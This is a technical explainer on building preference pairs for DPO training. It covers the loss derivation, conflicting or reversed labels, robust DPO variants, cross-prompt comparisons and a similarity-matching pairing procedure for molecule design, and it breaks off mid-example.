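# Building preference pairs for direct preference optimisation: conflicting responses, similarity matching and training stability

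## What DPO learns from a pair of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and a preference pair, which consists of one response marked as better (the chosen response) and one marked as worse (the rejected response). Hugging Face's documentation page *DPO Trainer* gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real responses can be thousands of words long, but the structure is the same.

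DPO comes late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and has had supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Developers who wanted to use comparisons at this stage used to train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with a single loss function computed directly from the pairs. In the paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, against 57% for the reinforcement learning method PPO.

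Most groups didn't find data and settings that worked for DPO, including surprisingly low learning rates, until the autumn of 2023. After that, as Nathan Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers used DPO or a variant of it to train Zephyr, Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and many other models. He adds that reinforcement learning did slightly better in several controlled comparisons, but people still use DPO because it is simple and lets them try out new data quickly. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a family of Japanese and English models post-trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, without reinforcement learning.

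Preference pairs are DPO's only training data, so whoever builds them largely decides what the model learns. Knowing exactly how the loss uses a pair helps explain what makes one good or bad.

### From a reward to a loss

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Software works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. DPO needs both the policy, π, which is being trained, and a reference model, π_ref, which is a fixed copy, normally of the policy just before DPO began.

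Suppose that some function r(x, y), the reward, gave the true quality of every response. DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback share the same goal, which is a high average reward from a policy that stays near the reference model:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they drift apart. The positive number β (beta) sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution, which researchers had worked out before DPO:

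π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

So the best policy starts from the reference model's probability for each response, scales it up by more the higher the reward, and then divides by a number that makes everything sum to 1. That number is the normalising term Z(x):

Z(x) = sum over every possible y of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Nobody can list every possible response, and even an estimate of Z(x) is expensive, so the formula looks useless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and solved for the reward:

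r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive when the trained model gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one. Anyone with both models can compute it.

What remains is to connect rewards to comparisons. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The model gives the probability that y⁺ wins as

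P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal rewards the probability is 0.5. A lead of 1 makes it 0.73 and a lead of 3 makes it 0.95. This is an assumption about how preferences behave, and real judges need not obey it, but it has a convenient property: only the difference between the two rewards matters. Put the formula for r into that difference, and the term β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It vanishes, leaving

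m = β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The DPO margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(m), which falls as the margin grows. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

### Why both responses must share a prompt

A prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, illustrates the cancellation. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the true rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1, then Z(x) is 1.86, and the best policy gives A a probability of 0.73 and B a probability of 0.27. The implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, each lower than the true reward by log Z(x), which is 0.62. Subtracting one from the other cancels log Z(x), so they differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do.

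Adding 5 to both rewards changes Z(x) enormously but leaves the best policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general result that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. Comparing responses to the same prompt therefore doesn't require knowing whether the prompt is so easy that every answer scores well.

If the chosen response answers prompt x₁ and the rejected one answers a different prompt x₂, the Z terms do not cancel, and the difference in reward contains β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂). In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) still make such comparisons, so that they can contrast a good answer to one question with a bad answer to a related one. They weight each cross-prompt comparison by how similar the prompts are, and argue that this makes it reasonable to disregard the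 difference between the two Z terms. That may work well enough, but it is an extra assumption that ordinary DPO does not need.

The rule applies to the prompt in the formula, even if a response was written for a different prompt. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used wrong programs written for other coding problems as the rejected responses. The loss still treated both responses as answers to one prompt, so Z(x) cancelled and the pairs were valid input. Models trained with these mismatched programs scored up to 1.28 percentage points higher on held-out problems than models trained with gibberish of the same length.

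DPO is designed to set two answers to the same prompt against each other in every pair, so doing this cannot by itself be an error. If the loss swings up and down during training, the cause must be which answers the builder paired, how the updates from different pairs combine, or settings such as the learning rate.

### What one pair does to the model

Training changes the model's parameters by following the gradient of the loss, the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, in reverse. The derivation takes two short steps. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is fixed, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of m, which is β [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]. The chain rule multiplies the two:

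∇loss = −β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

A training step moves against this gradient. The bracket gives the direction of the step: raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. The number σ(−m), which lies between 0 and 1, is a weight on the pair. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on the subject, labels it "how wrong", since it is large when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. (An appendix to the 2023 paper swaps the two responses inside σ, which would make the weight grow with the margin. The gradient in the paper's main text is the correct one.)

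Because of the weight, a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no further effect. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the chosen log-probability and lowering the rejected one without the weight. A log-probability can fall without limit, so nothing restricted how far training could lower the rejected one, and on Reddit posts the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

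The bracket in the formula is zero if the two responses are identical, so DPO learns only from differences between them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the learning signal also disappears across a whole dataset when the chosen and rejected responses come from the same distribution. The formula doesn't include the score that a judge gave each response, so a pair scored 9 against 2 enters training with the same weight as a pair scored 7 against 6. The gap in scores, or score margin, can influence the model only through the builder's decision to include the pair.

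### A worked example

Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model are the same. For every pair, each log-ratio, log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], is therefore 0, so the margin is 0, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and the weight is 0.5.

Suppose that β = 0.1 and that, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. Over a response of 200 tokens, a log-ratio of +2 amounts to only roughly 1% more probability on each token. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.474 and the weight is 0.378. The table compares this case with others, all with β = 0.1.

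| Log-ratio of chosen | Log-ratio of rejected | DPO margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| +10 | −10 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

In the row with −1 and −6, the chosen response has become less likely than it was before training, yet the loss is the same as in the row above because it depends only on the difference between the two values. This fall in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement, and it is not unusual. Hugging Face warns that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

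With a larger β, a pair's weight falls after a smaller shift in probabilities. For example, with β = 0.5, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of only 0.076. The pair then contributes little to further updates, which is why a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. The 2023 paper used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

Real runs begin where the arithmetic says they should. A sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, taken about 8% of the way through a run, has a loss of 0.684 and average implicit rewards of 0.054 for chosen responses and 0.032 for rejected ones. (Its column for the margin reads 0.002, a tenth of the difference between those two figures, so it pays to check how a tool defines what it prints.)

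### How people build the pairs

In the original recipe, the builder samples two responses to each prompt from the reference model and asks people which is better. Most builders now use a model as the judge, which makes it practical to sample more than two. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional procedure, known as best-versus-worst pairing. The builder samples n responses per prompt from the model, scores each with a reward model, takes the highest scorer as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and runs DPO on the resulting pairs. Five samples per prompt is common.

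LLM-jp-4 is a recent example. Its developers drew most of their prompts at random from the fine-tuning data and sampled four responses to each from the fine-tuned model at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The developers kept a pair only if the best score was above 6, the gap was at least 2 points, and neither response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. A separate set of safety prompts used a five-point scale and looser thresholds. This left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, on which they ran DPO for two epochs with β = 0.5.

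None of those choices follows from the loss function, and other builders make them differently. The main decisions are these:

- Who writes the responses. LLM-jp-4 used its own model's output for both sides of the pair. Cai and colleagues took chosen answers from GPT-4o and found that rejected answers from models smaller than the one in training worked better than its own failures.
- How many responses to sample, and which of them to pair. For one experiment Rafailov and colleagues sampled four per prompt and used all six possible pairs. Another option sets the best response against a random one from the rest. Best-versus-worst pairing has limits of its own, since Xiao and colleagues found that it stops helping, and can hurt, as the number of samples grows.
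- How big a score margin to require. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) drops only exact ties, a far weaker filter than a 2-point minimum.
- How many pairs to keep, and whether some prompts deserve none.
- How alike the two responses should be. The conventional procedure has no rule for this at all, and LLM-jp-4's filter covers only length. Scores of 9 and 3 might belong to two nearly identical texts with one fatal error between them, or to two texts that have nothing in common except the prompt.

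## When responses to the same prompt pull training in opposite directions

The loss in a DPO run sometimes swings up and down instead of settling. Ran, Li and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to design molecules in *MCCE*, attributed such swings to conflicting signals from high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same prompt. As a general claim about DPO this is wrong, because a model can make one answer more likely and another less likely at the same time. A conflict needs something more, such as an answer that is preferred in one pair and rejected in another.

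### A single pair does not conflict with itself

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.2, answer B 0.2, and all other answers together 0.6. Training the model to prefer A to B could change these to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A can gain the 0.1 that B loses, so raising A's probability is compatible with lowering B's.

The gradient formula shows that this holds in general. With a learning rate of η, one training step on a pair changes the model's parameters by η × σ(−m) × ∇m, where m is the pair's DPO margin. For a small step, the margin itself then changes by

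change in m ≈ η × σ(−m) × ‖∇m‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so a small enough step on a pair never lowers that pair's own margin. The change is zero only if the two answers have the same gradient. Almost identical answers have nearly the same gradient, so their margin barely changes, however far apart the judge's two scores are.

Using several high-against-low pairs from one prompt doesn't create a conflict either. If A and B are the high scorers and C and D the low scorers, each of the four possible pairs pushes A or B up and C or D down. Best-versus-worst pairing normally takes only one pair from each prompt, so there is no other pair from that prompt for it to conflict with.

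The updates from two preference pairs can conflict. The usual measure of gradient conflict is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is +1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, assume for simplicity that different responses have gradients of similar length, at right angles to one another. The cosines between the updates from two pairs are then as follows.

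| Two training pairs | Cosine |
|---|---|
| A over B, and A over C | +0.5 |
| A over B, and D over E | 0 |
| A over B, and B over C | −0.5 |
| A over B, and B over A | −1 |

Real responses share words and ideas, so their gradients won't be exactly at right angles. Still, the pairs in the last row of the table cannot both be satisfied, while those in the row above can, and people tend to treat these two cases as the same.

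### An answer that wins one pair and loses another

Suppose a judge ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the builder trains on all three pairs. Before the first step, every pair has a weight of 0.5. The A-over-B pair pushes B down by 0.5 and the B-over-C pair pushes it up by 0.5, so the two cancel. A gets two upward pushes and C gets two downward ones. Ma and colleagues write the net push on a response as a signed sum like this over all its pairs.

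The total update at the start is therefore β × [∇ log π(A) − ∇ log π(C)], which is twice the update from the A-over-C pair alone. Using all the pairs therefore initially trains the model in the same direction as pairing only the best and worst answers. With four ranked answers, the net pushes from best to worst are in the proportions 3, 1, −1 and −3.

The cancellation does not harm the ranking. Under the right-angle assumption, a step on A over B raises the A–B margin by 2 units and lowers the B–C margin by 1, because B falls. A step on B over C raises the B–C margin by 2 and lowers the A–B margin by 1, because B rises. Together they raise both margins by 1. If one margin becomes larger than the other, its pair gets a smaller weight, which corrects the imbalance. With an A–B margin of 2 and a B–C margin of 0.5, the weights are 0.119 and 0.378, so B gets a net push upwards.

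If the pairs fall into different batches, they add some noise, because B's probability drops at one step and recovers at another. A true contradiction requires a cycle, in which separate judgements prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking satisfies all three pairs, and their gradients cancel at the start of training. A judge who compares answers two at a time can produce such a cycle, which is impossible when each answer gets a single numerical score.

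Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, are more critical of middling answers. They sampled eight solutions to each mathematical problem, each with a different strategy, and argue that when training uses all possible pairs, only a quarter of the updates are clean and the other 75% are contradictory. The quarter is the share of pairs that include the best answer, 7 out of 28. The other 21 pairs only rank the remaining answers against each other. They may well be a poor use of training, but "contradictory" is too strong because a single ranking satisfies all 28 pairs.

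Their remedy is to pair the best answer with each of the other seven, so that no answer is preferred in one pair and rejected in another. The full method brought Qwen3 8B to 67.2% on the DeepMath benchmark, against 62.7% for ordinary DPO. It also included graded scores, repaired solutions and a second phase of training, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of pairs contributed.

### Labels that disagree

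Reversed labels are a more serious problem. Suppose that the same pair appears many times in the data, with A over B in 70% of the copies and B over A in 30%. If m is the margin of A over B, the average loss is

L(m) = −0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m)

The average loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.7, which means m = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847. Its value there is 0.611, and further training cannot lower it. The loss on a single copy is still 0.357 when A is ranked first and 1.204 when B is, so the average over random batches of 16 copies has a standard deviation of about 0.10. The loss curve can therefore keep fluctuating long after the model has learned all it can from the labels.

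The pushes balance at this point because each group's share of the copies times its weight is the same: 0.7 × 0.3 for the majority and 0.3 × 0.7 for the minority. The push is zero only on average, so each batch still moves the model a little.

The difference between the two answers' log-ratios is the margin divided by β, so with β = 0.1, a margin of 0.847 gives a difference of 8.47. If A and B were equally likely before training, A is now about 4,800 times as likely as B. The trained model therefore almost always favours A, even though a 70% majority might lead one to expect A about 70% of the time and B about 30%.

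Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, trained models on data in which people disagree. They took survey questions on global issues, with the distribution of answers in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and used GPT-3.5 to write responses expressing each opinion. In the preference pairs, the opinions in the chosen responses followed the country's real distribution, while those in the rejected responses were random. They then trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, two small older models, and tracked the margins on test pairs where the chosen response expressed either the most common opinion or the least common one.

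Under DPO, the majority's margin rose. The minority's margin was negative and kept falling, which means training moved the models away from the responses the minority had chosen. Yao and colleagues say this happens because opposite preferences can cancel in the loss. Strictly, only the gradients cancel, as the loss floor of 0.611 shows. The damage they found was a steady drift towards the majority, not an oscillation.

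Their alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), has the model generate a belief before its response. For the survey questions, the belief is a special token for one of six classes of opinion, followed by a short description. One part of the loss trains the probabilities of these tokens to match the distribution of opinion in the group. The other part is the DPO loss, with the chosen response's belief added to the context. Supporters' and opponents' preferences now apply in different contexts, so they no longer contradict each other.

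Both margins rose with GDPO. Yao and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' distribution of opinions and the real one, where 0 means identical. For Pythia-2.8B on the American data, the distance was 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.352 after DPO and 0.068 after GDPO. For GPT-2 Large, the figures were 0.261, 0.385 and 0.188. DPO therefore made both models less representative than they were after supervised fine-tuning. However, GDPO needs data with explicit beliefs and a separate model for each group. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) describes a related approach that puts the preference into the input and trains on both opposing sides at once, but with an ordinary next-token loss instead of DPO.

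Pooled labels also lose information about how strongly people feel. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people slightly prefer one response (a reward of 1 against 0.5) and the other 10% find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). That response has the lower average reward, −0.1 against 0.5, but it wins about 56% of comparisons, so DPO favours it.

Another example from the same paper shows that the choice of which responses to sample can change which one ranks first. Half the users give response A a reward of 6 and response B a reward of 1, while the other half give A 3 and B 9. B comes out very slightly ahead. If a third response, C, is added that everybody rates 2 and nobody likes best, A moves into first place because it beats C more reliably than B does, even though no one's opinion of A or B has changed.

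### Labels that are simply wrong

A reversed label can also be a mistake. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO is especially sensitive to mistakes because it gives the largest weights to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to their labels. If the model has correctly learned a margin of 3 for A over B, another correct copy of the pair has a weight of 0.047 and a reversed copy has a weight of 0.953, so one error carries about as much weight as 20 correct labels. Houliston and colleagues propose weakening the updates from pairs whose rewards are uncertain.

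Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the damage by reversing random labels in 19,852 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for two epochs, with three random seeds, and used a reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. A score of 50 means the two models' responses are equally good.

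| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The methods below DPO in the table all try to correct for errors. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) need an estimate of the share of labels that are wrong, ε, and here Luo and colleagues gave them the true value. The rDPO loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it, subtracts the expected contribution of the reversed labels:

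L = [(1 − ε) × L(A over B) − ε × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) compares the methods by the weight they give each pair. If DPO gives a pair a weight of w, cDPO gives it w − ε and rDPO gives it w + ε / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of labels that are wrong. With ε = 0.2, cDPO subtracts 0.2 and rDPO adds 0.33. When half the labels are wrong, the denominator is zero and there is nothing left to learn from the labels. Each method adjusts every pair by the same amount, so neither can identify the wrong labels.

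PLC-DPO and RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues' own method) adjust pairs individually, using the margins of the model being trained. RW-DPO leaves a pair unchanged if the model favours the response labelled as better, and reduces the pair's influence if the model strongly favours the other one. Both methods beat DPO even when no errors are added, scoring 53.8 and 52.8. Perhaps UltraFeedback already contains a fair number of bad labels, or perhaps reducing the influence of the most surprising pairs helps in general.

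RW-DPO was not very good at finding the errors, though. It flagged only 30–31% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. Luo and colleagues show that if reversed and correct labels are equally common and the true margin is d, even the best possible test using one label per pair makes a mistake with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). This is 30% for a margin of 0.847 and about 5% for a margin of 3, so labels on pairs with small margins can't be checked reliably without collecting another label.

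A builder can estimate beforehand which label errors would do the most harm. Reversing a label changes the direction of a pair's update but not the difference between the two responses, so the potential effect of a reversal can be calculated for every pair. Yang et al. (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, do this and remove the pairs with the largest potential effects. This also removes some useful pairs whose labels were correct.

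### Nearly identical prompts with different rankings

Preference data can contain contradictions even when no pair appears twice. Suppose one prompt contains the words "a short summary of this article" and another "a brief summary of this article", and A is preferred to B under one wording but B to A under the other. Although a model could learn to treat these prompts differently, in practice it processes them in almost the same way, so the two updates are almost exactly opposed. The effect is much like that of reversed labels.

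A changing scale can produce such reversals even when the judge is consistent. Some systems rescale each score by the mean and standard deviation of the current pool of candidates, as Ran and colleagues do for molecular properties. Suppose candidate P scores 0.8 and 0.3 on two properties, candidate Q scores 0.5 on both, and the builder ranks them by the sum of their rescaled scores.

| Standard deviations in the pool | P's lead on property 1 | P's lead on property 2 | Total |
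|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | +0.75 | −2.0 | −1.25 |

P wins in the earlier pool and Q wins in the later one, although neither candidate has changed. If candidates are ranked on a single property, P and Q cannot swap places within one pool, but a candidate that is well above average early on can be well below average later. A builder can avoid the problem by scoring old and new candidates on one fixed scale before pairing them. If the rankings differ for a good reason, such as a different reader or purpose, the builder should state that reason in the prompt. GDPO uses belief tokens for this.

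### Comparing answers across prompts

It can also be useful to compare answers to similar prompts. For example, a good explanation of photosynthesis may show what is missing from a bad answer about why plants need sunlight. Yin and colleagues' method, Relative Preference Optimization (RPO), is based on this idea.

A batch of 8 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, gives ordinary DPO 8 comparisons. RPO compares every chosen response with every rejected one, which makes 64. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and each comparison then gets a weight based on the distance d between the two prompts:

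weight ∝ exp(−d / τ)

The temperature τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. For each chosen response, the weights for all rejected responses add up to 1. Each weight multiplies the difference in implicit rewards before that difference enters the loss.

Yin and colleagues tested several weightings on Mistral-7B with Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. GPT-4 judged how often the model's responses beat the chosen responses in the test set.

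| Weighting | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Same prompt only (DPO) | 72.3 |
| All comparisons equal | 68.4 |
| 80% on the same prompt, the rest spread evenly | 69.9 |
| By similarity of prompts | 78.5 |

Diluting the contrasts between answers to the same prompt with others, by spreading the weight evenly, made the model worse. This suggests that contrasting answers to the same prompt is not harmful in itself. Only weighting by similarity improved on DPO. It also did so on other models and tasks, but the gain was 5 points for LLaMA2-7B on dialogue and only about 1 point for Mistral-7B on summarisation. It also needs large batches, since a small batch rarely contains related prompts. With 2 prompts per GPU instead of 8, RPO's win rate was 71.5%, slightly below DPO's.

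RPO has a theoretical difficulty because the normalising terms of different prompts don't cancel. Suppose every answer to an easy question deserves about 9 out of 10 and every answer to a hard one about 3. The rejected answer to the easy question is then better than the chosen answer to the hard one, yet RPO treats the chosen answer as the winner. Yin and colleagues rely on the weighting to keep such errors small.

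That is reasonable for any single comparison, but the small weights add up. With τ = 0.5 and seven other prompts at a distance of 0.8, the same-prompt comparison gets a weight of 0.41 and the others get 0.08 each, or 0.59 together, which is more than half the total weight. The weights also shrink the margin inside the loss, much as a smaller β would, so some of the improvement may not come from comparing prompts. Yin and colleagues list the assumption of a constant Z among the method's limitations and suggest training a network to estimate it.

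### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

Two answers to the same prompt can differ in length, tone, format, choice of examples and other features, and all of these differences affect the gradient, as does quality. When a feature such as greater length appears in the chosen answer in some pairs and in the rejected answer in others, it adds variance to the updates but doesn't make the labels contradictory.

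A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that every pair contributes a quality signal of 1 to the update, plus irrelevant variation with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Averaging over a batch of 16 leaves the signal at 1 and divides the standard deviation by √16 = 4, giving 1.25, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. If the two answers in each pair are more alike, so that the standard deviation is only 1, the batch noise is 0.25 and the ratio is 4.

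If the noise follows a normal distribution, a batch with a ratio of 0.8 points the wrong way about 21% of the time. With a ratio of 4, this happens about 3 times in 100,000. This difference is the best argument for matching the two answers, and it applies even when they don't conflict.

More data also solves this problem, but it can't solve the problem of reversed labels. A batch of 400 very different pairs has the same ratio of 4 as a batch of 16 similar ones. With labels split 70 to 30, the average loss stays at 0.611 or above however large the batch is. These numbers are illustrative, and they hold only if closer matching leaves the quality signal intact. If the irrelevant difference usually favours the chosen response, averaging doesn't remove it, and the model learns it as though it were quality.

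### Is it really conflict?

Researchers can measure gradient conflict directly, but they rarely do. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on one objective, such as helpfulness, and then on another, such as harmlessness. During the second stage, the researchers compared the current gradient with the gradient for the earlier objective. Across four datasets and both orders of training, the average cosine lay between −0.007 and +0.028, which means the gradients were almost exactly at right angles.

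The earlier preferences sometimes weakened anyway. On Anthropic's dialogues, the average margin for helpfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.228 after training on harmlessness. But on UltraFeedback, where the objectives were instruction-following and honesty, training on either one improved the other. A model can therefore lose a preference even when the gradients don't strongly oppose each other, so such a loss doesn't prove there was a conflict.

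These measurements cover only the small set of added parameters that the researchers trained (about 1% of the model's total), at five to eight points in each run. They also compare whole objectives rather than individual pairs. In the Anthropic data, fewer than 1% of prompts overlapped and no pair had reversed labels, so the near-zero cosines don't rule out sharp conflicts between individual pairs for the same prompt.

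An oscillating loss is even weaker evidence, because it has several common causes unrelated to how the answers were paired. One is a learning rate η that is too high. On a bowl-shaped loss, ½hθ², each gradient descent step multiplies the parameter θ by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 1.9, θ crosses the minimum at every step. If ηh is above 2, each step also takes θ further from the minimum, so the loss rises. In a real network the curvature h varies, so the loss can rise and recover repeatedly even when all the labels agree.

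Small batches also make the loss fluctuate. Some pairs are harder than others, so the average loss varies from batch to batch even if the model stays the same. A builder can check this by freezing the model and computing its loss on a series of batches. Any swings then come from the mix of examples. With the 70–30 labels, going from 16 to 256 examples per batch cuts the standard deviation of the loss from about 0.10 to 0.024. This makes the loss curve much smoother but doesn't reduce the disagreement among the labels.

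When a system generates new responses and trains on them in rounds, the loss tends to fall during each round and jump when the next round starts with new pairs. If the system also replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round, every margin returns to 0 and the loss to 0.693, however good the pairs are. To show that the pairing caused an unstable run, a builder would have to change the pairs while keeping the learning rate, batch size and schedule of new data the same.

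## Matching chosen and rejected responses on similarity, step by step

Ran and colleagues posted the first version of *MCCE* in October 2025, and a revised version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. To stop their loss from fluctuating, they changed how they paired molecules. Previously, they could pair any high-scoring molecule with any low-scoring one. Under the new rule, both molecules in a pair should be about equally similar to the ones in the prompt.

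### Two models searching for molecules

MCCE searches for molecules that do well on five measures at once. QED, a standard index of how drug-like a molecule is, and predicted binding to the enzyme JNK3 should be high. The difficulty of making the molecule and its predicted binding to the dopamine receptor DRD2 and the enzyme GSK3β should be low. Results are given as fitness, which Ran, Wang and Allmendinger defined in *MOLLM* (2025), an account of the group's earlier system. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, with the ones that should be low reversed, and fitness is their sum with equal weights, so a perfect molecule would score 5.

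The search starts with 100 random molecules from ZINC, a database of drug-like compounds. At each step, the system picks two parent molecules and puts them in a prompt with a short description of each property and a request for two new molecules that combine the parents. The system writes molecules as SMILES strings, which represent chemical structures as text.

GPT-4o, whose parameters outsiders cannot change, takes turns answering with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model that Ran and colleagues could train. Software scores the new molecules and picks the next population of parents. Half are the molecules with the highest total scores. The other half are unique molecules with the best trade-offs, starting with those that no other molecule matches on every measure and beats on at least one. At intervals during the search, which covers 5,000 candidates, the system trains Qwen on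 the prompts, molecules and scores it has collected.

Ran and colleagues tried three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning on molecules that outscored their parents made Qwen repeat itself. Reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward, was unstable, and large penalties for bad molecules could leave the model unable to write valid ones. DPO worked better, but in the first attempt, which paired high and low scorers from the same prompt, the loss oscillated. They blamed this on conflicting responses. That diagnosis is doubtful, but their remedy of matching responses on similarity may still work.

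### How the matching works

Ran and colleagues measure how much two molecules resemble each other by the Tanimoto similarity of their molecular fingerprints. A fingerprint lists the small groups of neighbouring atoms, called features, in a molecule. The similarity is the number of features two molecules share divided by the number that appear in either one, so identical fingerprints score 1. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5.

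With that in hand, the system builds pairs as follows.

1. Compute the prompt-response similarity of every recent candidate, meaning its similarity to the material in its own prompt. Pool both models' candidates and take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ.
2. Keep only candidates whose similarity lies between μ − σ and μ + σ.
3. Sort the candidates from all prompts by score. The top 30% form the high pool and the bottom 30% form the low pool.
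4. For each recent prompt, look for a chosen response in the high pool with a similarity between μ + ⅔σ and μ + σ. If there is none, lower the bottom edge of this band to μ + ⅓σ, and then to μ.
5. If there is still none, accept a candidate from the top half of the scores.
6. Find the rejected response in the same way, using the low pool and then the bottom half.
7. If either response is still missing, skip the prompt or draw one at random from the relevant half.

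When several candidates qualify, the system takes the highest-scoring one or picks one at random. By default, it makes one pair per prompt, so the number of prompts caps the number of training pairs.

The three similarity bands share an upper edge, and all of them lie above the mean. The procedure therefore tends to select molecules that are more similar to their parents than the average candidate. If similarities follow a normal distribution, the filter in step 2 keeps about 68% of candidates, and the three bands contain 9%, 21% and 34%.

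The score pools cover all prompts, so a molecule must score well in absolute terms to enter the high pool, not just beat its sibling. If scores are normally distributed, the 30th and 70th percentiles are about 1.05 standard deviations apart, so the scores of a pair drawn from the two pools differ by at least that much. However, a prompt with two excellent parents may have no candidate bad enough for the low pool. When the system falls back on the top and bottom halves, pairs have no minimum score margin.

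### A worked example

Suppose the mean similarity is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The filter keeps similarities from 0.35 to 0.65. The strictest band is 0.60–0.65, the next is 0.55–0.65 and the widest is 0.50–0.65. Suppose also that the high pool starts at a score of 4.0, the low pool ends at 3.4, and the median score is 3.75. One prompt has these five (invented) candidates:

| Candidate | Score | Similarity to prompt | Score pool | Similarity check |
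|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 0.22 | High | Fails filter, too far from parents |
| B | 4.1 | 0.62 | High | Strictest band |
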